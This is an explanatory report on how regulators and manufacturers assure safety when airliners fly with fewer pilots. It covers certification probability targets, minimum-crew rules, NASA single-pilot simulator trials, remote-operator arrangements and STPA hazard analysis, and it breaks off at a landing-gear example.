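# Assuring the safety of aircraft and ships that operate with fewer crew

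## What certification requires, and what changes when crew are removed

Reduced-crew operations are flights or voyages with fewer people at the controls than today's rules or practice require. Large airliners fly with two pilots. Manufacturers are developing systems that would let one rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, and more distant proposals would put a single pilot on board for the whole flight, or none. Merchant shipping is undergoing a similar change under the International Maritime Organization's code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). In all these cases, a machine takes over work that a trained person used to do, and the manufacturer and the operator must show the regulator that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one. This standard is known as an equivalent level of safety.

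That is hard to show, because existing approvals rely on the crew. When engineers argue that a failure on an airliner is tolerable, part of the argument is often that a pilot will notice and deal with it. Without the pilot, the argument no longer holds, even if the equipment is unchanged.

### Three approvals

An airliner carries passengers under three approvals. The type certificate covers the design, and every aircraft built to that design relies on it. The airline holds an operator's certificate, which covers its procedures, training and supervision. Each pilot holds a licence, a medical certificate and a type rating, which is a qualification to fly that model. In Europe, the design of large aeroplanes must meet CS-25, a code published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), while small aeroplanes with up to nineteen passenger seats fall under CS-23. The American counterpart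 of CS-25 is Part 25 of the federal regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) administers. CS-25 and Part 25 share most of their paragraph numbers, so engineers use "25.1309" or "25.1523" to refer to either text.

The approvals are supposed to back each other up. In its guidance on *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs after it, EASA describes equipment design, training and operating procedures as separate contributions to safety that need to be balanced. It also concedes that authorities used to accept some cockpit features that encouraged errors, assuming that training or procedures would compensate, and that this assumption can often be wrong.

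A smaller crew affects all three approvals. *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, EASA's rulemaking plan for flights where one pilot rests during cruise, lists five regulations to amend: those on air operations, pilot licensing, controller licensing, air traffic services and the rules of the air. The aircraft design also needs a special condition.

### Severity, probability and assurance

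Paragraph 25.1309 is the general safety rule for an aeroplane's systems. It deals with failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it caused by one or more failures or errors, taking into account the phase of flight and the surrounding conditions. The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or misbehaved and assign each resulting failure condition to one of five classes. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the equipment that could cause it.

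| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the pilots | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | Slightly more work | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin | Significantly more work, or discomfort | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
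| Hazardous | Large loss of margin | Distress or workload so great that their performance is unreliable | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

EASA traces the figure of one in a billion to historical records, which indicated about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Roughly a tenth of those accidents were traced to the aeroplane's systems, which gives one per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, and it seemed reasonable to require that a new design do no worse. Nobody can check that total until someone has analysed all the aircraft's systems together, so the rule-makers assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions.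 They divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which allows each a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years accumulates 75 million hours, so a condition exactly at the limit has an expected 0.075 occurrences in the life of the fleet. That fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", an event that nobody anticipates in the entire operating life of the type. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause seven or eight accidents in the same fleet, a rate that only just meets the 10⁻⁷ target.

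The 10⁻⁷ budget covers system failures, which caused a tenth of the historical accidents. The other nine-tenths, including those caused by crew mistakes, fell outside it. Today, an accident caused by a pilot misreading a situation is classed as operational. If an automated system replaces the pilot and makes the same mistake, the mistake becomes a system failure condition and has to fit within the 10⁻⁷ budget along with the system failures already counted there.

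Besides meeting probability limits, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with a few narrow exceptions. A combination of failures that could cause one is acceptable if it is rare enough. Special rules apply to latent failures, which neither the crew nor the maintenance staff yet know about, such as a backup that has already failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American guidance on 25.1309, gives an example in which the chance that a latent failure is already present is 1 in 1,000. The remaining equipment may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

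These sums work for parts that wear out or break at random, but not for mistakes in a specification or a line of code, which are present from the first day and show up only in certain circumstances. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing every state it can enter, but complex equipment has too many states to test or even list. Authorities therefore accept development assurance instead, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them, and verifying the design against them, with more rigour where the harm would be worse. The industry standards that both regulators recognise (ARP4754 for whole systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware) grade this rigour from A to E in design assurance levels, now called development assurance levels. At level A, software tests must show, among other things, that every condition in a logical decision can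 change the outcome by itself. If the architecture includes two independently developed items that guard against the same failure, they may not both need the highest level.

An assurance level is easily mistaken for a measured failure rate because tables list its letter beside a probability. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA by engineers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, states that current practice has produced safe aircraft, but that nobody really understands which parts of the practice make them safe. This hardly matters for a conventional autopilot, because the method has decades of service behind it, but it matters much more for a machine that does a co-pilot's job, which has no such record.

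The severity of a failure depends partly on how much extra work the crew can handle. A failure that significantly increases the workload of two pilots is classed as major. If the same failure would overload a pilot flying alone so much that they couldn't be relied on to perform accurately, it is classed as hazardous. The permitted probability then drops by a factor of a hundred and the usual assurance level rises from C to B, even though the equipment hasn't changed. An applicant who removes a pilot therefore has to reassess every entry in the old hazard assessment that mentions workload.

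### Who has to be on the flight deck

Paragraph 25.1523 makes crew size a matter of design. The American text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (1964), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering the workload on each member, how easily the right person can reach and work the necessary controls, and the kind of operation the aircraft is to perform (by day or night, for instance, or in icing). The criteria are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25*, which lists six basic functions that the crew must be able to perform: control of the flight path, collision avoidance, navigation, communications, operating and monitoring the engines and systems, and command decisions. It also lists workload factors, including the accessibility and simplicity of the controls, the mental effort of diagnosing a malfunction, the monitoring that systems need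 en route, and duties that take someone away from their seat. The last factor, the incapacitation of a crew member, applies only where an operating rule requires two pilots.

Because 25.1523 specifies no number of crew, crews could shrink. Long-range airliners of the 1940s and 1950s often had a flight-deck crew of five, made up of two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio replaced the radio operator, and self-contained navigation equipment replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who looked after engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrical power, lasted longest, partly because American rules required one on airliners over 80,000 pounds with type certificates from before 1964. Whether later designs needed one depended on the workload test. Regulators approved jets such as the Douglas DC-9 and Boeing 737 for two pilots in the 1960s. In 1981 a US presidential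 task force judged two pilots sufficient for the coming generation of larger airliners as well, and the Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 soon entered service with two-pilot crews.

Each of those crew reductions left two people on board who could fly the aircraft, check each other and take over from each other. Going from two pilots to one removes both the checking and the backup, so the record of the earlier reductions is weak evidence about whether that step is safe.

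In Europe, an operating rule, ORO.FC.200, sets the minimum number of pilots. As EASA summarises it, commercial flights need two pilots at their stations in any turbojet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. A single pilot may fly commercially at night or on instruments only in a turboprop with nine passenger seats or fewer.

The design rule and the operating rule can set different minimum crews for the same aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study for EASA by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, names several small jets, including the Pilatus PC-24 and the Honda HA-420, whose type certificates allow one pilot if certain equipment is installed. The operating rule still requires two when a European company flies such a jet commercially. For large aeroplanes, the report concludes that CS-25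 could in principle accommodate a single pilot if legislators lifted the restriction in ORO.FC.200 and the applicant showed that one person can manage all six functions in every phase of flight.

One of the main reasons given for the two-pilot rule is the number of lives at stake, since an airliner may carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as the small aircraft that fly with one pilot. The severity classes do not reflect this difference, because the FAA counts two deaths as "multiple fatalities" in a safety assessment. A condition that kills two people and one that kills three hundred are therefore both catastrophic and face the same limit. Any extra protection for the three hundred has to come from outside the severity classes, and the two-pilot rule has been one source of it.

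### From two pilots to none

The systems that would take over crew work are called increasingly autonomous systems. The term comes from a 2014 report on autonomy in civil aviation by the US National Research Council, which used it for a range of capability and did not draw a line between automatic and autonomous. Alves and colleagues adopt the term for a spectrum that runs from today's autopilots and remotely piloted aircraft to the highly sophisticated systems that the extreme cases would need. They concentrate on systems that do much of the work while a human still has a part in it, because they find many of the harder problems there. The kind of task is what matters for assurance. Conventional automation does well-defined jobs, mostly within one subsystem, such as holding an altitude or managing fuel. Pilots integrate these jobs into a flight while they run the radios, watch the weather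 and work out which procedure applies. An increasingly autonomous system takes on some of that integrating work.

How much of it the system takes on depends on the operation. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot is at the controls for long periods of the cruise while the other rests on board. Both pilots still handle take-off and landing. Under EASA's principles, the crew can return to two-pilot working at any time unless one pilot is incapacitated. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), a large commercial aircraft has only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing. In pilotless flight, there is no pilot on board. A remote operator may supervise or control the aircraft over a data link, or the automation may have to manage without an operator, at least while the link is down.

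### The pilot as the fallback

All of these arrangements run into the same difficulty, which Alves and colleagues state most directly. Safety assurance currently relies on transferring authority from an automated function to a human. An autopilot disconnects when it receives inconsistent sensor readings or otherwise meets a situation outside its certified capability. Engineers have treated disconnection as safe because a pilot is there to take over, and Alves and colleagues judge that the formal hazard analyses mostly do not examine that assumption.

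In their guidance, EASA and the FAA ask applicants whose safety analysis relies on crew action to verify that the system gives the expected indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to do what is necessary in time. Both regulators state that quantifying the probability of crew error is not currently feasible. If the indication is recognisable and the action doesn't overload anyone, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the action. In effect, a calculation made up largely of very small probabilities treats the pilot as a component that always works.

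Verifying these assumptions about the crew can involve pilots, human-factors specialists and simulator trials. Under the American guidance, applicants now also consider what follows if the crew do not respond as expected in the time available, and have to change the task or the system if the result is unacceptable. But the checks apply to a particular kind of crew. EASA's guidance on cockpit equipment is based on qualified people who are trained on that equipment and sitting in their normal seats. A pilot asleep in a bunk does not meet that description, and on a pilotless aircraft nobody could. A lone pilot does meet it, until a cockpit fire or a persistent fault takes up all of that pilot's attention. The automation is also most likely to hand over control at such times.

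Handover from autopilot to pilots can fail even with a full crew. Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic in 2009 with three pilots, and the captain had just left the cockpit for his rest when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two pilots in the cockpit stalled an otherwise flyable aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

If no dependable human can take over, the automation has to keep working through its own faults. Engineers call this a change from fail-stop to fail-operational design. It is expensive partly because it lengthens the exposure time, the period during which a failure would be critical. Analysts often assume that this period is short, such as the last minutes before landing. Suppose a function fails at random once in a million hours. The chance of losing it is 5 in 100 million over a three-minute window, but 1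 in 100,000 if the aircraft depends on it for all of a ten-hour flight. The designer has to offset this two-hundredfold increase, usually with more redundancy.

Redundancy does not help in situations that the designers could not certify the system to handle. For such cases, Alves and colleagues propose that an increasingly autonomous system should "never give up". If it had no airspeed data, it could hold pitch and thrust constant, as the procedure for human pilots recommends, and perhaps improve on this by using the last good air data and the current groundspeed. When United flight 232 lost all hydraulic power in 1989, the crew steered with the engines alone, and an adaptive controller might do the same. Nobody could certify either manoeuvre as safe, so Alves and colleagues would relax the certification requirements for these modes. They would also have air traffic control treat the aircraft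 as one that has declared an emergency, and have the system land as soon as possible.

The proposal seems hard to avoid if the alternative is a machine that switches itself off with nobody to take over. The paper describes two ways it could go wrong. An applicant might put merely difficult cases into the relaxed category to escape the full requirements, or the system might enter such a mode when nothing warranted it. A pilot who departs from procedure in an emergency answers for that judgement afterwards, but for an automated system the manufacturer must define in advance what counts as an emergency, and the regulator must agree.

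## Working out what the removed crew member did

A manufacturer that wants a machine to do a co-pilot's work must first establish what that work is. Manuals set out procedures, and licensing rules list the skills a pilot must demonstrate, but much of what a co-pilot contributes is habit and judgement that nobody has needed to write down.

The two pilots of an airliner split the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists. The pilots can swap roles, so each has to be competent in both. Removing one pilot therefore removes not only a set of monitoring duties but also the person who would fly while the other dealt with a problem.

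### An inventory of tasks

Alves and colleagues made their inventory using cognitive work analysis, a method for describing complex jobs. The analyst describes the constraints on how the work can be done, rather than the sequence of actions people follow today, so the description should still hold when a machine does the job differently.

The analysts relied on one consulting pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. The pilot first listed what has to happen in each phase of a flight, without saying who does it, and then went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing in detail. The cruise scenario, from Seattle to Phoenix at 35,000 feet, included a blocked airspeed probe and icing. In the approach scenario, the controller changed the runway. In the emergency scenario, the co-pilot fell ill with no alternative airport within 25 miles. For each function, the analysts noted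 what triggers it, what information it needs, what it produces and what pilots currently do.

The list includes tasks that any manual would cover, such as "select flaps" and "lower gear". It also includes "look outside", "construct mental picture of traffic" and "monitor party line". Monitoring the party line means listening to the controller's exchanges with other aircraft on the same frequency, which is how pilots learn of turbulence or delays ahead. Alves and colleagues assume that an automated crew member would communicate with controllers by speech recognition or over a digital link. A link that carried only the aircraft's own messages would eliminate the party line, and an engineer who had never seen it on a list of tasks might not notice.

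Other gaps are harder to see because pilots build up the knowledge over thousands of hours of flying. For example, a steady loss of airspeed can be a sign of ice on the wings. The amount of loss that calls for action depends on the type and size of the aircraft, and a pilot who knows the type well is likely to notice the problem before a novice does.

One pilot and three detailed scenarios are a limited basis for specifying what a crew member does, and Alves and colleagues describe their requirements as a representative subset. Corporate flying also differs from airline flying. For example, the pilot's list includes checking fuel prices at the destination. An omission at this stage is particularly dangerous because nobody designs or tests a function that isn't in the requirements.

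### From a task to a requirement

Alves and colleagues turn tasks into requirements written in a restricted form of English that software can translate into formal logic. One example is the speed brakes, surfaces that add drag when an aircraft is too high or too fast before landing. Today, the pilot flying asks for the speed brakes, and the pilot monitoring deploys them and confirms that they are deployed.

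To automate the second half of that exchange, the designer first decides whether the system waits for an order or proposes the action. A system that waits deploys the speed brakes when the conditions for using them hold and the pilot has given the order. A system that proposes must ask the pilot for confirmation and receive it before acting. Another requirement keeps the speed brakes retracted if the pilot orders them when the conditions do not hold. Others cover messages, including one for a hardware fault and one that answers a pilot who asks why nothing happened. The brief exchange between two people has become nine requirements, and none of them defines "the conditions to deploy speed brakes", which would need its own requirements.

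Two of the nine requirements conflict. If the pilot orders the speed brakes at too high a speed, one requires the system to keep them retracted, while the other requires it to warn the pilot and ask for confirmation. The speed brakes therefore stay retracted even if the pilot confirms the order. Alves and colleagues leave open whether the pilot may insist, since that depends on how much authority the system has. Two people would settle this in conversation, with the captain having the last word, but someone has to decide before the flight how a machine will respond.

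The same problem appears in their other examples. When signs point to a fuel leak, the system alerts the pilot, opens the checklist and works through it. Under the sample requirement, if the system cannot complete an item, it reports this and goes on to the next one. Yet in the accompanying discussion they call for a system that can judge whether to go on, start again or ask for help. Under another requirement, the system repeats a controller's instruction if the pilot hasn't acted on it within a certain time, which they leave as "XX". A human colleague would decide when to repeat it by looking at how busy the pilot was.

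Emergencies are even harder. American rules allow the pilot in command to deviate from any flight rule as much as an emergency requires. To give a machine the same freedom, its designers would have to specify the right deviations for every emergency or train it on reports of past emergencies.

### Four challenges for a smaller crew

Alves and colleagues group the difficulties of assuring such a system into four challenges, which they call integration, CRM, "never give up" and unconventional implementations.

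Engineers could automate integration, the pilots' work of combining separate systems into one flight, in three ways. They could write explicit requirements, train a system on the behaviour of human pilots, or give a system a model of a complete flight from which it plans as it goes. Alves and colleagues expect explicit requirements to be brittle in situations that nobody foresaw, and machine learning to be even more brittle. A system trained on examples can learn only the emergency procedures that those examples contain. For assurance, they propose an independent monitor that compares the actions of both the pilot and the automation with a simple model of safe flight. The full logic for retracting the landing gear may be complicated, but the monitor needs only a rule that the gear should be up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. The rule is easy to check except for deciding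 what counts as an emergency, which requires the judgement that the simple model was supposed to avoid.

Crew resource management (CRM) is the trained practice of sharing tasks, information and decisions among crew members. The industry adopted it after United flight 173 crashed in 1978, when a crew preoccupied with a landing-gear problem ran out of fuel. Alves and colleagues suggest that second opinions may be the essential reason for having two pilots. An automated crew member would have to question doubtful commands and explain why, quickly enough to be useful. Research on explainable AI usually assumes that the person receiving the explanation has no view of their own. But in many crashes, such as that of Air India flight 855 in 1978, the pilot flying misunderstood the situation and held to that view while colleagues objected. The system and the pilot may also disagree for a mundane reason,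 such as one of them using an older edition of the manual.

Cross-checking, in which one pilot verifies what the other has done, is part of the same practice. Rutten and colleagues expect aircraft systems to take over some of it for predictable tasks. A lone pilot would have to check the rest of their own work. This is much weaker protection, because a pilot who set the wrong altitude after mishearing the controller will compare the setting with the same misheard number and find that it matches. EASA's 2014 proposal for CRM training set a minimum of 8 hours of initial instruction for pilots who fly complex aircraft alone and 24 for pilots in crews, which suggests that much of the subject concerns working with another person. A monitor can verify a few CRM principles on an automated flight deck, for instance that at every moment either the pilot or the system has accepted responsibility for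 flying. Alves and colleagues see simulation, experiment and experience as the only ways to achieve productive dialogue between pilot and system.

The demand that automation "never give up", and so keep flying beyond its certified limits, also affects how work is divided in the cockpit. The system might offer to fly while the pilot looks for the fault, and the pilot would have to decide, under pressure, whether to accept uncertified help. Alves and colleagues think the safe-flight monitor could keep the system from entering this mode without cause.

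The fourth challenge is unconventional software implementations. Under current guidelines, airborne software should be predictable. A planner that searches through possible actions may take too long to find one, although engineers can check the model it searches. A learned function has no readable design and is often defined only by training examples, with no written requirement to test it against. Alves and colleagues note that engineers turn to learning mainly where they cannot write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. The undocumented part of a co-pilot's job fits that description well, so the tasks that are hardest to specify are the most likely to be given to learned software, which is the hardest kind to assure.

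### What happens when the second pilot is missing

An inventory cannot show how much difference the second pilot makes. Accident records are little help, because investigators cite the crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the flights that a crew saved. NASA's Langley Research Center and the FAA therefore removed the second pilot in a simulator and recorded what changed. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises the main findings, and *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues) describes the hardest kind of case in detail.

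Thirty-six pilots from five airlines took part, in 18 crews of a captain and a first officer. All were current on the Boeing 737-800, and they flew a full-motion simulator of that aircraft on a route from Denver to Albuquerque, with storms along the way and a live controller on the radio. The experiment compared three configurations:

- two pilots at the controls;
- one pilot flying while the other rested, cut off from the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and returned two minutes after a call;
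- one pilot alone for the whole run.

After normal flights, the researchers introduced six failures: unreliable airspeed, a broken drive shaft, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, a runaway rudder trim and the loss of both generators. Some triggered no initial warning, and others disabled the autopilot.

When there was a failure on board, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than those in either of the other configurations. Pilots coped with overload by dropping tasks, and made errors and omissions as they did so. Pilots made errors in every configuration, and lone pilots made more than crews with a resting pilot, though the error analysis was unfinished at publication. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately, and held their flight path better.

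Participants also rated safety after each run. On normal flights, they found both two-pilot configurations acceptable or nearly so, and flying alone unacceptable. When something failed, they judged that two pilots at the controls preserved safety, though only narrowly in the generator and rudder failures. They generally rated the resting-pilot configuration unacceptable during failures, and flying alone completely unacceptable.

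The generator failure leaves a 737 on battery power, which is guaranteed for only 30 minutes, and without autopilot, autothrottle, weather radar or the right-hand displays. The pilot in the left seat has to fly by hand while someone finds the checklist and chooses an airport. After this failure, crews with a resting pilot took almost four minutes longer on average to start the right checklist than crews with both pilots present. For failures that left the autopilot working, the gap was about two minutes, which matches the delay the experimenters had built into the resting pilot's return. The other two minutes seem to come from having to fly by hand without a second pilot.

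According to the main report, every pilot completed a safe landing, but that seems generous given the generator runs. One lone pilot never extended the flaps and touched down at 200 knots, above the tyres' design speed, instead of about 140. A crew with a resting pilot landed harder than the aircraft's design limit. Both aircraft ran off the side of the runway at high speed before the pilots steered them back on. Another lone pilot continued an approach that he should have abandoned.

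With only six runs in each configuration, the experiment could not show whether some of the differences were real or due to chance. The delay in starting the checklist was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in how well crews followed the glideslope, the descent path to the runway, was not (p = 0.352). Nearly everyone, including full crews, flew the approach 20 knots above the reference speed, although the usual criterion for a stable approach allows only five. The sample requirement that Alves and colleagues wrote for an automated pilot allows 20, so those approaches would have counted as stable under it.

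The cabin pressure results count most against the idea that two pilots are always better than one. The main report cites knowledge of how the generators affect pressurisation as an example of what a second pilot can add. Yet in the generator runs, every crew lost cabin pressure except one pilot flying alone, and no crew managed the cabin altitude effectively. Nobody reset the air-conditioning units that supply the pressure. Two pilots with the same training can have the same gap in their knowledge, and the second then adds little. An automated system that reset the units would improve on the crews in this experiment, even if it performed worse than them on other tasks.

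Boeing designed the 737 cockpit for two people, the participants normally worked in pairs, and the researchers gave them neither new automation nor training in flying alone. The solo runs therefore measure what is lost when a pilot leaves and nothing takes over the work. NASA wanted this information to find out what new systems would have to do. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, published by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, cites the experiment as evidence that single-pilot operations compromise safety. This is a fair reading for today's airliners. For an aircraft designed around one pilot, the experiment shows what work would have to be replaced but not whether it can be. The safety ratings need more caution than the measurements because the pilots who gave them have jobs at stake. The results also cannot provide an accident rate, because the researchers chose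 the failures for what they would reveal, not for how often they occur.

### Who takes over the work

*How To Make the Most of Your Human*, a NASA paper on cockpit design, recommends deciding first why a human is needed on the flight deck, then allocating functions to suit that role and using automation to make up for specific human weaknesses in it. The paper argues that giving each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better, makes poor use of pilots, though this is the obvious way to reassign the second pilot's tasks.

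Rutten and colleagues review five arrangements for flying an airliner with one pilot in the cockpit. The table compares them on three things a second pilot provides.

| Arrangement | Cross-checking | Help with a failure | Taking over from the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the aircraft | Pilot checks own work | None in the cockpit | Nobody |
| Back-up pilot among staff on board | Pilot checks own work | Back-up, once in the cockpit | Back-up, if still proficient |
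| Automation | Automation, for predictable tasks | Automation, for failures its designers foresaw | Automation, if it can fly and land unaided |
| Remote operator shared among flights | Pilot or automation until the operator joins | Operator, if free and the link works | Operator, if free and the link works |
| Remote operator for each flight | Operator, while the link works | Operator, while the link works | Operator, while the link works |

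Flying an airliner with one pilot and no changes to the aircraft would extend a practice that regulators already permit for some small aircraft. Rutten and colleagues rule this out because regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aeroplanes, including less demanding limits on system failures. The solo runs in the NASA experiment came closest to testing this option, and their results also support ruling it out.

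The back-up pilot could be a flight attendant, an air marshal or an airline pilot travelling to work. One would have to be on every flight, which removes much of the saving, especially on cargo aircraft that carry no other staff. They would also need regular practice to stay proficient. They would help only in emergencies, so the main pilot would still do the routine monitoring and cross-checking alone.

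Automation could do more of that work. Some aircraft already have systems that descend automatically after a loss of cabin pressure, guide the pilot to an airfield within range after an engine failure, or land the aircraft when a passenger presses a button. These systems act once something has gone wrong, and none would challenge a pilot who was continuing a bad approach. If the automation must also cover incapacitation, the aircraft must be able to fly and land itself, and the pilot spends long stretches watching it, interrupted by sudden, difficult decisions. Rutten and colleagues found that manufacturers had published too little detail about their planned systems for anyone to judge whether those systems would be as safe as a second pilot.

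A shared remote operator would watch several flights and give full attention to any that ran into trouble. *Enhanced ground support*, a paper that draws on four simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes a version of this arrangement in which automation would do most of the monitoring and verification. Ground staff would help the pilot assess anything abnormal, and a ground pilot would act as first officer in risky or busy situations.

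One operator can support several flights only if they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose an operator has ten flights, and each independently needs undivided attention for 1% of the time. Two or more will then need it at once for about 0.4% of the time. But problems on different flights are often linked. A storm or a closed airport can affect all ten within the same 15 minutes, so the service would need enough spare operators to cover bad days.

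The operator also joins a situation that someone else has been handling. In the generator runs, pilots who came back from rest flew less accurately and more variably than crews that had been together throughout, even though they had worked with their colleague for over 20 minutes before landing. Etherington and colleagues had expected the two groups to perform alike. A ground operator would have less information, with no view from the window and no feel of the aircraft's motion. For changes of shift, Rutten and colleagues expect an overlap of five to ten minutes and a briefing, as in air traffic control, but an emergency may not allow that long.

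A remote operator dedicated to one flight doesn't have to divide attention between flights or join one late. Rutten and colleagues still consider this arrangement unrealistic, because it uses as many pilots as today and makes communication between them harder. With either a dedicated or a pooled operator, the data link becomes safety-critical once a person on the ground holds part of the crew's authority, as *Cyber Safety and Security for Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, another NASA paper, points out, and it needs protection against attack as well as breakdown. If the link fails, the pilot is alone in a cockpit designed on the assumption that a second person would help.

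## Finding hazards shared between people and automation

Once a manufacturer has decided which of the co-pilot's tasks will go to a machine, the remaining pilot or someone on the ground, it has to find out how the new arrangement could cause an accident. The established methods examine what happens when equipment breaks or malfunctions. They work well for hydraulics and electrics but are weaker on accidents in which all the equipment works as specified and the pilot and the automation act on different assessments of the situation.

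### The conventional sequence

Aircraft safety assessments usually follow SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft, Systems, and Equipment* (2023), which replaced a 1996 edition. The standard excludes security threats, which need a separate analysis. The process starts with a functional hazard assessment, which the 1996 edition treated as a single exercise. The new edition assesses the aircraft's functions separately from those of each system, according to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide by the vendor Jama Software.

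For the serious failure conditions, engineers then build fault trees. A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, such as "landing gear still up at touchdown". The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those things, and stops at failures of single parts whose rates can be estimated. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures when both must happen and, as long as they are small, adds them when either is enough.

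Suppose the hydraulic system fails to extend the landing gear once in 100,000 landings, and the back-up, which lets the gear fall under its own weight, fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both systems fail once in a billion landings (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹). Suppose also that a jammed door blocks the gear, however it is released, once in ten million landings. The probability that the gear fails to extend then rises to about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per landing, which is about a hundred times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the door.

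Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction to a fault tree. Engineers list the parts and the ways each can fail, then trace the effects upwards. For example, if a sensor sticks at "down and locked", the cockpit display shows the landing gear as down even when it isn't. The analysis can reveal causes that the fault tree left out.

A complete tree would also have a branch in which the gear works but nobody lowers it. Analysts don't quantify crew error, so they normally assume that a trained crew lowers the gear. This is reasonable with two pilots and a checklist. But when one pilot shares the task with a machine, much of the new risk is in the branch the analyst left out.

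### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground, are dangerous in flight, so the software kept them locked until it detected a landing. It checked for about 6.3 tonnes of load on each main landing-gear leg and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more (Thomas, 2018). The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the water without spinning up. The pilots knew they were on the ground but could not override the software. It released the reversers nine seconds after touchdown, too late to stop the aircraft from running off the end of the runway and catching fire.

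A fault tree built from component failures would not include this accident, because the software worked as designed. The mistake was in the requirement, which used load and wheel speed as evidence that the aircraft was on the ground and did not allow for a landing in which both would be missing. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, argue that the growing complexity of aircraft automation has made flawed requirements and harmful interactions much harder to recognise.

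The form of conventional safety requirements contributes to the problem. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes one that limits unintended braking of all the wheels late in the take-off run to fewer than five occurrences in a billion flights. This sets a reliability target, but it doesn't help the designer of the brake controller decide when the controller should brake, what information it needs, or what to do if the pilot disagrees.

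Automation that acts as a crew member adds to these interactions. Alves and colleagues point out that it may swap the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring with the human pilot during a flight, and that methods that focus on component failure cannot deal with the resulting hazards.

### How STPA works

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens because someone or something gave an unsafe command, failed to give a necessary one, or gave a safe one that had no effect. A broken part is one of many possible reasons for these failures. The standard guide, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), divides the analysis into four steps.

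Analysts first agree which losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They then define hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. For example, an aircraft touching down without its landing gear locked down is a hazard, whatever the cause.

Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Each controller, human or machine, issues commands and receives feedback. Each also has a process model, which consists of a pilot's beliefs or a computer's stored values about the thing being controlled. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded, producing a false touchdown signal. The computer then switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. Thomas (2020) uses the same kind of diagram for a pilot who raises the nose at low airspeed because he or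 she believes thrust is increasing or soon will be.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when safety requires it;
- the controller gives it when it creates a hazard;
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long, if it is a command that lasts.

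Each entry names the controller, the type, the command and the context, a format Thomas set out in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. The context matters most, because few commands are unsafe in every situation.

Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. They look for reasons the action might seem reasonable to the controller, such as missing feedback or a wrong process model, and for reasons a correct command might not take effect. They then turn the unsafe actions and scenarios into requirements. In the Warsaw case, the unsafe action "the software withholds the reversers when the aircraft is on the ground" would have become a requirement to release them on the ground, and the analysts would have asked how the software could tell that the aircraft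 was on the ground.

### Who lowers the landing gear

Alves and colleagues tried the method on an aircraft with one pilot and an automated crew member. In a two-pilot crew, the pilot monitoring usually lowers the landing gear on the pilot flying's instruction, after checking that conditions are suitable. With one pilot, either the pilot or the automation can lower it. They intended the exercise as a demonstration, not a complete analysis.

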